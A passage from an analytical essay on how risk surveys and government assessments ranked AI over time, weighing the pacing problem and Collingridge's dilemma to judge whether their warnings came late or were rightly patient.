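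If the Forum ran the survey for its January 2027 edition in the same weeks as in 2025, from mid-August to late September, some respondents answered just before the alarm and others during it. Comparing the two groups would show how far two weeks of headlines can move the ratings of senior people, provided that early and late respondents are otherwise alike. The most interesting result would be AI's two-year rank, which has barely moved for any other reason. A rise or fall in that rank will be hard to interpret without the comparison.

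### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers and ethicists use the term "pacing problem" for the widening gap between technologies that change quickly and the laws and institutions meant to oversee them. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert made the phrase familiar with a 2011 book of essays. Legislatures need majorities, regulators must consult and courts wait for a case, so the rules often describe an earlier version of the technology.

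The government assessments fit this account, since officials had to finish a methodology, clear classified material or wait for a contract, and the full results took between 23 and 31 months. The surveys fit it less well. Allianz could change an entry on its questionnaire without a majority, and the Global Challenges Foundation could keep a chapter without anyone's permission. Two of the longest gaps in the first table belong to organisations that could have acted within weeks.

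Surveys also have a timing problem, because their answers go out of date between editions. The Forum's answers are almost four months old on the day of publication and about 16 months old when the next edition replaces them. The UN's will be well over two years old by its next report, if it keeps its two-year interval. Weldon describes how much opinion can change in that time. Over 18 to 24 months, he writes, investors worried first that AI would not work well enough to repay its cost, then that it worked so well that it would ruin software companies, and finally that AI shares were overvalued and the boom too concentrated. A survey that asks once a year how severe "AI" is would record a single score whichever of these fears was behind it. Some of the fears would be counted under other risks, since the Forum's list has a separate entry for a burst asset bubble, which rose seven places to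 18th on the latest two-year list.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a harder version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies and households depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In his best example, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

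Older risk lists include many items that now look dated. In the 2024 edition of its barometer, Allianz illustrated new technologies with AI, electric vehicles and the Metaverse. The Forum's 2020 report discussed AI alongside 5G networks. In those years it wasn't obvious to most people which technology on the list would matter most, and few incidents supported the minority forecast that it might be AI, so neither institution was being careless.

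The second half of the dilemma is also becoming visible. Weldon puts this year's investment by the largest cloud-computing companies at about $800 billion. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to grow from 1.8 per cent of American output in 2026 to 2.5 per cent in 2027. Each year of such spending gives more companies, lenders and workers a reason to oppose a change of course, so late warnings are less useful than the same warnings would have been in 2022.

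Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which supports early risk assessments more than early laws. A country that wrongly bans a technology may lose an industry, but a publisher that adds an AI entry that gets no votes has only added one line to a questionnaire. The dilemma therefore excuses the institutions for not knowing in 2021 how dangerous AI was, but not for lacking an entry for it.

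### Late, or right to wait

Whether the assessments were late depends partly on which event the count starts from. ChatGPT made AI visible in late 2022, but it may not have made the world much more dangerous that winter. Someone who thinks the danger grew mainly with reasoning models could start counting on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. From that date, Allianz's respondents took 16 months to rank AI 2nd and AXA's experts took 25 months to rank it 1st, compared with 37 and 46 months from ChatGPT's release.

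The reports were arguably late, because people already knew about the danger. In 2016, AI researchers gave a catastrophic outcome a 5 per cent chance, and in 2020, 2021 and 2022 the Global Challenges Foundation explained how it might happen. Allianz's respondents named AI as the most worrying new technology in the 2020 edition. No new argument appeared in the spring of 2023. AXA's experts apparently gave an old argument much weight only after they saw a machine write fluent English, and by the logic of the flood insurance studies, this is a poor way to decide which dangers deserve attention.

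Waiting is easiest to defend where the assessment asked about the near future. In late 2023 and again a year later, Allianz asked its panel what would hurt their businesses in the next twelve months. Both times, the panel ranked cyberattacks first and AI well down the list. That ranking looks right in hindsight, since cyberattacks caused far larger confirmed losses than AI did. The Bulletin's board was also right not to treat ChatGPT, released 55 days earlier, as a reason to move the Clock.

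By the same standard, Allianz's 2026 survey appears to have ranked AI too high, because halfway through that year Allianz still had few confirmed AI losses. If the claims come later, as the company expects, AI would have deserved 2nd place in the edition for the year they arrive. Respondents who wanted to warn their industries about the next five years had no other place in the questionnaire to do so, which is a fault in its design more than in their judgement.

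Neither defence applies well to the British government or the Global Challenges Foundation. Patience means watching the evidence and deciding that it isn't strong enough yet. When the foundation dropped its AI chapter, it gave no sign of having weighed AI and found it less serious. British officials evidently took AI seriously, but they moved it into an analysis that appeared almost two years after the 2023 register. The UN's 17 months were simply a delay.

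The long-horizon surveys are the hardest to judge. Extinction, mass unemployment or permanent loss of control would not produce early insurance claims, so the lack of losses in 2026 is weak evidence about a ranking for the 2030s. AXA asked the experts who ranked AI 4th in 2023 about a period ending between 2028 and 2033, and those who ranked it 1st in 2026 about a period ending between 2031 and 2036.
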